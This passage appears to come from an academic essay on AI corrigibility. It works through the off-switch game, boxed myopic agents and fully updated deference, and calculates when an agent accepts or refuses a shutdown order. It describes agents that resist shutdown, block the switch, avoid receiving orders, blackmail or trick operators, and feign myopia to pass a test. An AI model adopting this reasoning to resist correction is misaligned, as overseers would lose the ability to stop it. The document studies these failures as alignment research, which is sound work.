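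Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its own values, not on reshuffled versions of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but the number of bad options doesn't make the person likely to take one. Training and moral learning make some reward functions far more likely than others, so the theorem, though still true, is much less useful for predicting what an agent will do.

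In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to apply the counting to trained agents. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that does as well as possible in training. They showed that a reward function favouring shutdown in a new situation can be turned into one that opposes it by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, provided the discount factor is high enough. Thorstad rejects the assumption that these reward functions are equally likely, arguing that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it never saw one in training.

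These criticisms don't affect the threshold in the running example, which assumes a single reward function and doesn't count alternatives.

### Short horizons as a safeguard

If a long horizon gives the agent more to lose from shutdown, a designer could give it a short one. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) develops this idea for an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types in replies and rewards. Its work is divided into episodes with a fixed number of steps, and it chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

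BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then its rewards for the episode are settled, so power over the outside world is of no use to it. A permanent stop between episodes doesn't reduce its rewards for the episode it cares about. A stop during an episode would deprive it of the remaining rewards, which gives it a reason to keep the operator in the room. Cohen and colleagues consider whether it might try blackmail, but don't think this is extremely dangerous, because the operator could defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving.

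The agent must also believe that the outside world can't affect its rewards. Cohen and colleagues note that it might instead believe its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and try to trick the operator into having someone change that number later. To discourage such beliefs, they give a lower starting probability to models of the world that need more memory during an episode. They assume that any accurate model linking the outside world to the current rewards needs extra memory. Under that assumption, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. They offer only an informal argument for the period before the agent settles on those models.

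#### Who decides what to learn

An agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to learn anything for later ones. If each episode of the running example lasts one period, the agent accepts shutdown just as a myopic agent would, and gives up the 8 that a trial was worth.

Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by having a human mentor explore instead of the agent. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and such an episode is more likely when the agent expects to learn more from it. In the running example, the mentor would run the machine once, at an expected loss of 0.1. If the machine proved good, the agent would then run it in every later episode, because it keeps what it has learned even though it cares only about the present. This recovers the full 8, and a person now decides whether to take a risk in order to learn.

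The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of it calling on the mentor shrinks towards 0. They also prove that its reward per episode eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. This would require the agent to simulate the whole world, so nobody could run the algorithm as it stands. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a longer version of the work, stresses that these results depend critically on exploration that seeks information, because random exploration fails in general environments.

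Even a perfect version of BoMAI would be rewarded for convincing the operator, who may not be able to tell whether an answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could deal with convincing but wrong answers by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal.

#### Whether a short horizon survives long tasks

Thornley finds it promising to train agents to be impatient by giving them less reward for later successes, but expects each increase in patience to make an agent both more useful and more willing to spend resources on influencing its shutdown. Thornley thinks an agent with no patience would look to us as if it were flailing wildly. The length of the horizon in real time depends on how long a step lasts. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, which is ten seconds for an agent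 that acts ten times a second.

Long tasks give designers a reason to lengthen the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives after 100 steps has about 0.00003 of its full weight, so the agent has almost no reason to work towards it. An episodic agent needs an episode at least as long as the task. If the running example came in episodes of 1,000 undiscounted periods, the threshold at the start of an episode would be odds of 1 to 100, and the agent would refuse nearly every order to stop. Designers could divide the task into short episodes and reward each part separately, but someone would then have to judge unfinished work. This would make it easier for the agent to earn rewards by being convincing.

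Training on short episodes may not produce an agent that cares only about the current episode. BoMAI has this objective by definition because its designers wrote it into the algorithm, but a trained network may learn a different one. If nothing an agent does in one episode affects the next, an agent that cares about all its future rewards will behave like a myopic one in training. Thornley raises a similar worry about training agents not to tamper with a shutdown button, since good behaviour in training could reflect a general aversion to tampering or only a set of narrow aversions. Thorstad's reply to Krakovna and Kramar offers some reassurance, because agents do carry the concepts they learn into new situations. But rewards that fit both horizons equally well don't determine which one the agent learns.

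A developer could test whether an agent is myopic by offering it a small loss in this episode in return for a larger gain in the next. If the agent accepts, it has a longer horizon than its designers intended. If it declines, it may be myopic, or it may have recognised the test and given up the gain to appear myopic.

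## Which beliefs make accepting the command optimal

If designers can't count on a short horizon, whether an agent stops on command depends on what it believes about its machine and its overseer. The odds threshold L(1 − g) applies to an agent that considers two kinds of machine, can tell them apart after one period, and learns nothing from the order itself. An agent may not meet all of these conditions.

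### When nothing beats shutdown

Suppose the agent is sure that the machine earns either −0.1 or −5 in every period. Running it once would show which, but the agent would stop in both cases, so it accepts shutdown however patient it is. The same is true whenever the agent assigns zero probability to the machine being better than shutdown, because every period of running then has an expected reward of 0 or less, whatever the agent has learned.

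Even a tiny probability that the machine is good is enough to break this condition. Suppose the agent gives odds of one to a million that the machine is good, with the usual rewards of +1 and −10. It will try the machine if its effective horizon, 1/(1 − g), is longer than ten million periods. For an agent that acts ten times a second, that is less than twelve days. Designers could set the probability to exactly zero, but then the agent would expect harm from a good machine even after years of watching it work, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

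### A wider belief with the same mean

If a good machine earns 2 per period and a bad one loses 19, the expected reward of the next period is still 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 19 = −0.1. But the value of running rises from 8 to 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 19 = 16.1. The agent has more reason to run even though the possible loss is almost twice as large, because it suffers the loss only once and can keep collecting the gain.

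More generally, let X be the machine's reward per period, which the agent learns by running it once. Running is worth

E[X] + g/(1 − g) × E[max(X, 0)].

The first term covers the next period, and the second covers the later periods, when the agent runs the machine only if X is positive. In the running example, the sum is −0.1 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.

Spreading the belief out around the same mean raises the second term only if the spread crosses zero, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If a bad machine loses 5 or 15 with equal probability, instead of 10 for certain, running is still worth 8. An agent is therefore harder to shut down if it is unsure whether it does harm at all, but not if it is only unsure how much.

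This holds for an agent that maximises expected reward, but a cautious agent may respond differently to a small chance of a large gain. A machine with a 10 percent chance of earning 8 and a 90 percent chance of losing 1 also has a mean of −0.1, and the agent that maximises expected reward values running it at 7.1. An agent that weights each improvement by the square of its probability, as in the earlier example of risk-weighted utility, values running it at −1 + 0.01 × 81, or about −0.2, so it accepts shutdown.

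### Slow and expensive evidence

Suppose a period of running reveals the machine's quality only with probability q, and otherwise leaves the agent's belief at 0.9. The agent then expects to lose 0.1 in each period until it finds out. If V is the value of running, then

V = −0.1 + 0.9[9q + (1 − q)V], which gives V = (8.1q − 0.1)/(0.1 + 0.9q).

When q is 1, this value is 8, as before. When q is 0.1, it falls to 3.7, and when q is below 1/81, it is negative and the agent accepts shutdown. A monitoring fee for each period of waiting lowers the value more when evidence is slow. A fee of 0.5 reduces the value from 8 to 7.5 when one period is enough, but from 3.7 to 1.1 when q is 0.1, because the agent expects to pay it many times.

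Evidence may also come from the rewards themselves. Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, studies an activity that yields successes at random times if it is good and none if it is bad. In terms of the running example, running always uses up resources worth 10 per period, and a good machine also produces successes worth 11 per period on average. Let λ be the average number of successes per period, and r the rate at which the agent discounts the future. Let η be the net gain from a good machine divided by the loss from a bad one, here 1/10. Guo shows that the agent should stop once its probability that the machine is good falls to r/(r + (λ + r)η). In odds, the threshold is

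(1/η) × r/(r + λ).

If successes are so rare that the agent learns almost nothing, the threshold is close to 10, as it is for a myopic agent. With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, the threshold is 1, and an agent that starts from odds of 9 to 1 reaches it after about 2.4 periods without a success. The agent would refuse an uninformative order before that point and accept one afterwards.

Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, contrast this with activities whose only news is bad. Suppose a bad machine, instead of losing 10 every period, breaks down about once in ten periods and loses 100 each time. Ten periods without a breakdown raise the odds that the machine is good from 9 to about 24. An agent whose harm is rare but severe therefore becomes harder to shut down the longer nothing happens. The opposite is true of an agent waiting for a rare success.

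### The command as evidence

Now suppose the order does carry information. The overseer always orders shutdown when the machine is bad, and orders it with error rate e when the machine is good. An order is then e times as likely from a good machine as from a bad one, so it cuts the odds from 9 to 9e. The agent accepts shutdown if

9e ≤ L(1 − g).

With L = 10, this allows an error rate of up to 1/9 at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 1/90 at 0.99.

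| Discount factor | Threshold odds | Highest error rate at which the agent accepts | Share of orders that are mistaken at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 11% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 9% |

The last two columns differ because good machines are common. An overseer who stops 10 percent of good machines and all bad ones stops 9 good machines for every 10 bad ones, so 47 percent of the orders are mistakes. At a discount factor of 0.9 the agent still accepts shutdown, because a trial would lose slightly more than it gained, but at 0.99 it refuses.

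Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, also use a 10 percent rate of mistaken shutdown orders as an example. They argue that people will make more mistakes as the plans they judge become longer and more complicated. If they are right, a longer horizon makes the overseer err more often and the agent tolerate fewer errors. They suggest asking people to judge only small, simple steps, but this takes more of the overseer's time. Neth sees no good reason to expect very low error rates in practice.

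A shutdown order is also weaker evidence that a machine is bad if the overseer sometimes misses bad machines. If the overseer fails to stop a bad machine with probability m, the odds that a machine is good after an order are 9e/(1 − m). With m = 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the highest acceptable error rate e falls from 11 to 9 percent.

An agent that doesn't know the error rate should use the rate it expects on average. Suppose it expects the overseer to err 1 percent of the time, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an intruder controls the button and would press it regardless. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 10 = 10.9 percent, just low enough for the agent to accept at a discount factor of 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.99, even a 1 percent chance of an intruder makes it refuse.

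A second overseer can make up for a high error rate. If the first overseer errs 20 percent of the time, one order leaves the odds at 1.8, and the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 refuses. If a second overseer, whose errors are independent of the first's, gives the same order, the odds fall to 0.36 and the agent accepts. The odds don't change if the first overseer repeats the order more firmly, unless that overseer has checked the machine again.

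### Agreeing in advance to obey

The overseer might instead ask the agent to defer before anyone has inspected the machine. If the agent agrees, it will run the machine only if the overseer allows it, and the overseer never allows a bad one. Deferring is worth 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 = 9(1 − e), while the usual trial is worth 8. The agent agrees to defer if 9(1 − e) ≥ 8, or e ≤ 1/9, which is the same threshold as for accepting the order afterwards.

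For any probability p and total weight W, deferring is worth p(1 − e)W and the trial is worth pW − (1 − p)L. Deferring is at least as good when peW ≤ (1 − p)L. Dividing by (1 − p)W gives pe/(1 − p) ≤ L/W, which means the odds after an order are at most L/W.

The thresholds match because the agent agrees to obey only if it would have obeyed anyway, which is also why binding added little in the hotel example. An overseer therefore can't overcome an agent's reluctance by asking for its consent early, unless the agent will learn something in the meantime that would make it less willing.

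### Giving up a good machine

An agent that accepts an order with a 47 percent chance of being mistaken will often give up a machine worth 10. It hasn't reasoned badly, because an optimal learner with no overseer makes the same kind of mistake.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed this for a seller who chooses among a few prices without knowing the demand at each. A run of poor sales at the better price can lead the seller to switch to another. Sales at the new price carry no information about demand at the old one, so the seller may never discover the mistake. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended the analysis to a wide class of problems with discounting. They found that the agent's belief always converges, but not always to the truth. Economists call this incomplete learning. Brezzi and Lai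 (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, attribute it to discounting, because experimenting risks a loss today and the better decisions it makes possible count for less when they come later.

The version of the running example with random successes shows how often this happens. With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, the agent stops after about 2.4 periods without a success. This rule stops every bad machine and one good machine in nine, which is the same error rate the agent would tolerate in an overseer who never misses a bad machine. The rates match because the agent stops in both cases when the evidence has cut the odds that the machine is good from 9 to 1. Evidence that always appears with a bad machine cuts the odds by that much if it also appears with one good machine in nine.

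De Lara suggests that many countries made this kind of stop when they gave up nuclear power after a bad outcome, the 2011 accident in Japan, raised their estimate of the risk. This interpretation does not test the theory.

Incomplete learning, in which an agent never identifies its best option, depends on the alternatives being uninformative. In *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis study activities whose expected rewards all depend on one unknown number, so running any of them provides information about the rest. With discounting and no deadline, the optimal learner eventually settles on the best activity. An agent that shuts down gets no such information, so it can't discover that accepting the command was a mistake.

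### Where agent and overseer disagree

An agent and an overseer with the same payoffs, belief and horizon solve the same problem, so they choose the same stopping point. In the running example, both would stop at odds of 1 or less.

Suppose the agent and the overseer start from the same belief, but only the overseer sees the results of inspecting the machine. The overseer orders shutdown only if the results cut the odds that the machine is good from 9:1 to 1:1 or lower. Any such result is at least nine times as likely from a bad machine as from a good one, so the order is also at least nine times as likely if the machine is bad. An agent that knows all this will accept the order without hearing the overseer's reasons. The overseer also can't stop a good machine with probability above 1/9 without departing from the belief or the payoffs they share with the agent.

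An overseer and an agent will keep disagreeing about shutdown only if they differ in some way, such as how much they discount the future. If both think the machine is good with probability 0.3, an overseer with a discount factor of 0.9 will want to stop it and an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 will want to run it. Sharing evidence can't settle that disagreement, although it might settle one that arose because they had seen different evidence.

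In Guo's model, a principal, who corresponds to the overseer, delegates the activity to an agent who puts more value on successes relative to the resources the activity uses. Guo suggests that this may be because success helps the agent's career, or because the activity is only one of the principal's many responsibilities. The principal and agent would agree on what to do if they knew whether the activity was good, so they disagree only about how long to keep trying to find out.

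Suppose the overseer's η is 0.1, as before, and the agent's is 0.2. The overseer would stop when the odds fall to 1, and the agent when they fall to 0.5. If the odds start at 9, the overseer would stop after 2.4 periods without a success and the agent after 3.2.

The agent in Guo's model also knows more than the principal about how promising the activity is. The principal can't rely on the agent's report, because an agent with a low estimate would report a higher one to get more time. If the principal can restrict the agent but can't pay it, the best arrangement is a sliding deadline. The agent can choose to stop at any time before the deadline but must stop when it arrives. Encouraging news extends the deadline. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain that the principal updates its belief from the evidence as if the agent had no private information, and ends the activity when that belief reaches a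 cutoff.

Suppose the deadline is three periods. An agent that privately starts at odds of 3 to 1 will stop on its own after 2.0 periods without a success, although the overseer would have preferred 1.2. An agent that starts at 50 to 1 has to stop after three periods, although an overseer with the same information would have allowed 4.3. The arrangement therefore gives weak projects too much time and the strongest ones too little.

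The principal has no reason to change this deadline later. But if the agent is too eager to stop, the best arrangement requires a commitment the principal would later want to break. In *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, McClellan (2022) studies a related case where an agent with different preferences runs the tests and can abandon them. The best approval rule in that case depends on the history of the tests, and the standard for approval falls as testing continues.

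Guo assumes that the agent must stop at the deadline. The model shows how an overseer with a working off switch should use it on an agent that wants to run for too long, but it gives the agent no reason of its own to leave the switch working.

### When the agent's prior is wrong

All these calculations use the agent's own probabilities. Carey (2017) asks in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* what happens if programmers make an error that the agent doesn't know about.

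In Carey's example, a human recommends actions to an agent that is free to ignore them. A safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, because θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the human knows which. One agent in ten has a sign error in its formula and calculates 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. This agent is uncertain about θ and assigns it the right probabilities, but the risky action looks better to it for either value of θ, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. In the 5 percent of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This reduces the average by 2.5, and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human expects to lose overall.

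Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty agent thinks a rational human would never want to stop the risky action, so it treats the order as a random mistake. No order can persuade it, since nothing it considers possible makes shutdown the better choice. This is the reverse of the agent that was sure nothing could beat shutdown.

Carey then considers an agent with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The human can now recommend the safe action and order shutdown if the agent tries the risky one. This yields a value of 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty agent can avoid receiving the order, it does so and the losses return. Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down also fails, because working agents then shut down too and do no useful work.

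The negative average depends on Carey's numbers. If only one agent in a hundred were faulty, the error would reduce the average by 0.25, and the human could still benefit on average. The faulty agent would refuse to obey however rare such agents were.

An error in the reward function is more serious than a mistaken belief about the machine, because learning corrects the belief only if the agent reads the results correctly. In the running example, an agent that is far too confident in its machine may ignore a correct order, but it sees the loss of 10 after one period and stops. If its reward function also has the wrong sign, it reads that loss as a gain and keeps running, for a total loss of 100.

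Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that when an agent's prior is misspecified and its data depend on its actions, the long-run outcome must be a form of Berk–Nash equilibrium. Roughly, the agent's action looks best under whichever of its models best fits the data that the action produces. For some starting beliefs, the agent is almost certain to settle on a particular outcome of this kind. Because the true model may not be among those the agent considers, settling doesn't show that it has found the right answer.

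A check on the agent's model can fail for a similar reason. Milli and colleagues had suggested that a robot obey at first, and later use its own judgement only if its model predicted the human's orders well. Carey imagines a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, and the robot passes the check because it predicts this perfectly. The robot then carries out the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot permanently ignores shutdown orders while its model appears flawless.

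### Whether a calibrated prior is enough

One reply is that the prior is at fault, not the idea of obeying because of uncertainty. An agent convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream won't believe them when they ask for chocolate, but an uncertain agent might. In a comment on the post co-written with Freedman, Gleave argues that people wouldn't want an assistant that asked for approval before every minor action. Asking only when it is really uncertain seems better, provided that its uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90 percent of the time when it says 90 percent.

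Suppose the faulty agent in Carey's example thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its formula has the wrong sign. It assumes that the human picks an action at random less than 1 percent of the time, so if the formula is right, the human will recommend the safe action less than 0.5 percent of the time. If the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the human will almost always recommend the safe action. After that recommendation, the agent thinks there is at least a 91 percent chance that the risky action is worth −50, so it obeys. Even if it had started with only a 1 percent probability of a sign error, the recommendation would raise that to about 50 percent, and it would still obey.

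This works because someone anticipated sign errors. Carey argues that an agent would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers will have to rely on approximations, which can contain their own errors. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post recommends putting many different models in the prior. That makes the prior less likely to omit the true model, but doesn't guarantee that the agent gives that model enough weight for an order to change what it does.

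In a comment on *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, Paul Christiano argues that assuming a good prior sets aside the problem many researchers wanted to solve. They expect the agent's prior to be wrong, and hoped that its willingness to accept correction would protect people when that happened. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the agent's prior, reward function and list of possible actions all contain errors.

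## Learning from people without obeying them

An agent with a good prior and a reliable overseer may still refuse to stop, because it can learn what the overseer knows and then act on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the off-switch game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information.

In the one-period version of the running example, if the overseer errs 20 percent of the time, deferring is worth 0.52 and the agent defers. Suppose the agent can instead block the switch and inspect the machine with an error rate of 5 percent. Following the inspection is worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.805, so the agent would give up as much as 0.285 for the chance to do so. The overseer's opinion would then no longer change the agent's decision. If the machine passes, the odds that it is good are 171 to 1, and an order to stop would cut them to about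 43 to 1, still well above the 10 to 1 needed to run the machine for a period. If the machine fails, the overseer's approval would raise the odds to only 1.9 to 1.

The result of the off-switch game therefore requires more than a calibrated agent and an informative human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as also "hostage to the information architecture", which here means the sources the agent can reach without deferring. These sources may provide facts as well as information about preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted could need an off switch, because the person might know a crucial fact that the robot doesn't. But an agent that keeps running may be able to learn that fact too.

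### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this limit into a general objection by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The objection concerns an agent that is unsure what its goal should be. Programmers shut an agent down when they think that its goal is wrong and that they can do better without it. If the agent shares their doubt and thinks they know more, it might want to be shut down for the same reason.

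The case for this hope has three premises:

1. The right goal is one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and the agent initially gives each a probability of 1/3.
2. No single outcome is close to the best for all three.
3. What people do depends on which function is right. If it is U₂, people left to themselves will bring about an outcome v₂ that is fairly good by U₂, and similarly for the others.

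Suppose the agent comes to favour U₁ and starts to pursue it, but then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and that U₂ and U₃ are equally likely. It can carry on with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, pursue the average of U₂ and U₃, or shut down and leave the matter to people. If m is the best outcome by the average, shutdown is the best of these five policies when

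½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃).

For example, suppose the agent would score 100 by pursuing the right function, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 55 by compromising, while people would score 70 whichever function is right. The agent then prefers shutdown, which yields 70, to compromising, which yields 55. Shutdown can be the better option even when people are less capable than the agent, because they pursue the right function.

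The inequality does not always hold. If U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples, a universe filled half with each would probably score better on average than anything people would do. A wider range of possible goals strengthens the case for shutdown. With a thousand equally likely goals and no useful compromise, a guess would achieve on average a thousandth of what was possible, and people would only have to do better than that for shutdown to be the better choice.

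Yudkowsky objects that the agent has a sixth policy, which is to avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as it can about which function is right, and then pursue that function. If the agent learns the answer for certain, this policy is worth 100, compared with 70 for shutdown. It is still better than shutdown if the agent is right only 75 percent of the time. But delay can make it worse than shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward while the agent learns, the 100 falls to 72.9 if learning takes three periods and to 65.6 if it takes four.

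Like the agent in the running example, this agent refuses shutdown because of what it expects to learn and do later, even if it hasn't learned anything yet. To overcome this, designers would need an agent that deferred even given all the evidence it would eventually have, which explains the problem's name.

Arbital also draws a stronger conclusion. Once the agent has taken in all the evidence it can get, it will act on some goal T. Any remaining uncertainty won't affect its behaviour, because the agent can average over it. Arbital argues that such an agent will be as hard to shut down as one built to pursue T from the start, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent will foresee this and resist shutdown now. The agent can't yet predict which goal it will settle on, or it would already have settled on it. But it can predict that, whatever the goal is, it will want to be the one pursuing it.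 It also has a reason to stop programmers from correcting the rule by which it learns its goal, because the corrected rule would lead to something other than T.

### Hiding the evidence

If designers remove the sixth policy by making the agent believe that it can't find out which function is right, they also remove its reason to shut down. Shutdown was worth 70 because people would do different things depending on whether U₂ or U₃ was right, and an agent that expects this can learn by watching them.

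Suppose instead that people would do the same thing in both cases, so their behaviour reveals nothing. For shutdown still to be worth 70, the outcome of what they do would have to average 70 across the two functions. A capable agent could then bring about that outcome, or a better one, without shutting down, so the compromise would be worth at least 70, not 55.

If the agent's uncertainty is unrelated to human behaviour, people are no better than the agent at choosing the right goal. The agent will eventually conclude that it has learned all it can and pursue the average of its possible goals, as if that were a fixed goal.

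This argument does not apply if people would work out what they want only because the agent had stopped, since the agent could not then learn the answer by waiting and watching. To rely on this exception, the agent would have to believe that its presence would prevent people from finding out, even if it left them alone.

Arbital suggests that designers may need to give the agent a different kind of doubt. When an ordinary agent sees people approach the shutdown button, it revises its beliefs and then trusts its new conclusion. Designers would want an agent that believes its conclusion will be wrong even after it has taken people's behaviour into account, and that people would do better. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has announced that whichever city the traveller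 chooses will be the fatal one. The agent would be in a similar position, except that it could escape by shutting down. Arbital offers this as a direction for research and doesn't say how to build such an agent.

### When the order covers only one action

Freedman and Gleave show that a robot can have a reason to ignore an order even if its overseer is always right and asking carries no penalty. Their version of the off-switch game lasts 100 rounds, without discounting. The robot has two actions, a and b, and does not know that a is worth −1 each time and b is worth +1. In each round it can act, propose an action, do nothing, or shut down. When it proposes an action, the human either approves or tells it to shut down, but the robot decides whether to comply.

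Suppose the robot proposes a and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that a is not worth doing. In a one-round game, it would have no reason to continue. With 99 rounds left, it can do nothing for the rest of this round and propose b in the next. If b is bad, the human will say so, and the robot will stop with a total of 0. If the robot thinks b is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 per round, staying on is therefore worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 on average. Since asking loses nothing, the robot would stay on even if it thought b had only one chance in a thousand of being good.

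The problem arises because the human has too few possible replies. A human who wants b but not a can reject a only by ordering shutdown, so the order carries no information about b. Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait", which means that the robot should stay on but not take the proposed action. A rational human will now say "wait" if b is good and order shutdown only if neither action is good. The robot then gains nothing by ignoring the order.

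This solution depends on the human using the replies correctly. Suppose that when b is good, the human mistakenly orders shutdown instead of saying "wait" 10 percent of the time. An order then lowers the probability that b is good from 1/2 to 1/11. Staying on to ask about b is worth 99/11 = 9 if the next answer is reliable, so the robot stays on unless asking loses more than 9.

The command will stop the robot only if it carries information about everything the robot might still do. If the robot has ten untested actions, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is about 65 percent. An overseer who has considered only the latest proposal has given the robot no reason to dismiss the others. The agent in the running example would be in the same position if it had a second machine and took the order to mean only that the first was bad.

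This makes it harder to follow Freedman and Gleave's advice to have people judge only small, simple steps, because the answers then carry less information about what else the robot could do.

### The overseer's knowledge now and the agent's later

Blackwell's ordering ranks one signal above another if the second is a noisy copy of the first. It helps show where the off-switch game and Yudkowsky's objection disagree. Garber and colleagues use this idea to compare what the agent and the overseer have observed. They call one side's observations redundant if the other side would learn nothing more about the state of the world from them. The side with redundant observations loses nothing by leaving the decision to the other, even if neither knows the whole truth.

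In the original off-switch game, the agent's observations are redundant. But an agent that can go on learning must compare what the overseer knows now with what it will know later itself. If it remembers the order, it will later know both the order and whatever else it has found out, so the order alone is a noisy copy of that later knowledge. By Blackwell's theorem, the agent can't expect to choose worse later for lack of information. It needs some other reason to stop, such as a loss while it learns, a delay, or doubt about its own reasoning.

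The agent in the running example accepts a shutdown order from an overseer who stops every bad machine and 10 percent of good ones. Now suppose the agent can find out whether the machine is good by examining it for two periods without running it. After the order, the probability that the machine is good is 0.47, so staying on is worth 0.47 × 0.81 × 10, or about 3.8. The agent now refuses to shut down unless it would lose about 2 or more per period by staying on. If it loses nothing by examining the machine, it refuses whenever the overseer has any chance of stopping a good machine.

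An overseer may also know much more than an order conveys. In the running example, that extra knowledge doesn't matter after the agent stops, because shutdown is worth 0 whatever the overseer knows. In Yudkowsky's example, people use what they know after the agent stops, so shutdown is worth 70. The agent has to weigh their knowledge against its own greater ability. If it expects to end up right about the goal 65 percent of the time, it should shut down, because continuing is worth only 65. At 75 percent it should continue, even though it would still know less than the people it ignored.

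### Trusting someone else's choice in every decision

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, identify what an agent must believe about an overseer to prefer that the overseer choose for it. They ask when you would give another person, whom they call an expert, power of attorney. The expert would make any decision for you, using the expert's probabilities and your utilities.

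They prove that you would want this in every possible decision if and only if you totally trust the expert. Total trust means that if you learned only that the expert's estimate of any quantity was at least a certain number, your estimate would be at least that number too. The same condition makes free information worth having, except that there the agent's own later estimates take the place of the expert's. They also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours, by every measure of accuracy on which people expect their own estimate to score better than any other fixed number.

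Total trust does not require you to copy the expert's opinion. In one of their examples, adapted here so that the overseer is the expert, the agent thinks its machine is equally likely to be good or bad. The overseer's probability that the machine is good is 0.9 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. If the agent learned that the overseer's probability was 0.9, it would therefore become certain that the machine was good. The overseer is less certain because they are unsure how far to trust their own judgement.

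If the agent tried the machine now for one period, the trial would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. The agent does better by letting the overseer choose, which is worth 5, because the overseer would try the machine if it was good and shut it down if it was bad.

But the agent can do better than deferring if it hears the overseer's opinion and then chooses for itself. Suppose the choice is between running the machine forever and shutting down. An overseer with a probability of 0.9 would shut it down, since running would be worth −1 to them, so deferring is worth 0. An agent that heard the overseer's probability before choosing would run every good machine and no bad one, for an expected value of 5. Total trust makes the overseer's choice at least as good as the one the agent would make now, but not necessarily as good as the one it would make after hearing the overseer's opinion.

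An agent would accept shutdown regardless of what it might learn later only if it expected to still prefer the overseer's present choice after learning it. It can't expect this if it might discover something that the overseer doesn't know and that would change the decision.

An agent can also trust someone on one subject but not on others. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Shutdown affects every decision the agent would have made later, whatever the subject. An agent that trusts the overseer only about the machine it is operating could accept an order to stop that machine and still have a reason to stay on itself.

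### Whether refusing does any harm

One reply to Yudkowsky is that an agent with a good prior refuses shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake. Russell defends this view in an exchange relayed in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. Russell says that an agent could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given the right one a probability of zero. If the agent's final goal were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than they would be through their own efforts.

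Russell also questions the sixth policy. Continuing to observe is itself an action, so the robot should announce it and let the human decide, as with any other action. Russell sees no problem with observing if it is certain to be harmless, but otherwise the argument for doing it without permission fails.

This answers Yudkowsky if the human never errs and has considered everything the robot might do, because a refusal then leaves the robot with nothing worth learning. It doesn't resolve the case where the overseer stops 10 percent of good machines. The agent there gained 3.8 by staying on to examine the machine, and it would expect to lose by asking permission if the overseer might wrongly refuse.

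Yudkowsky replies that the agent stops looking when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the trouble, which may be long before it is certain. He expects that, under any learning rule people now know how to state, the agent's average over the goals it still considers possible would then be disastrously far from what people want. A correct rule would produce an agent that nobody needed to stop, but if the programmers left out a line of code, the agent would not let them put it back.

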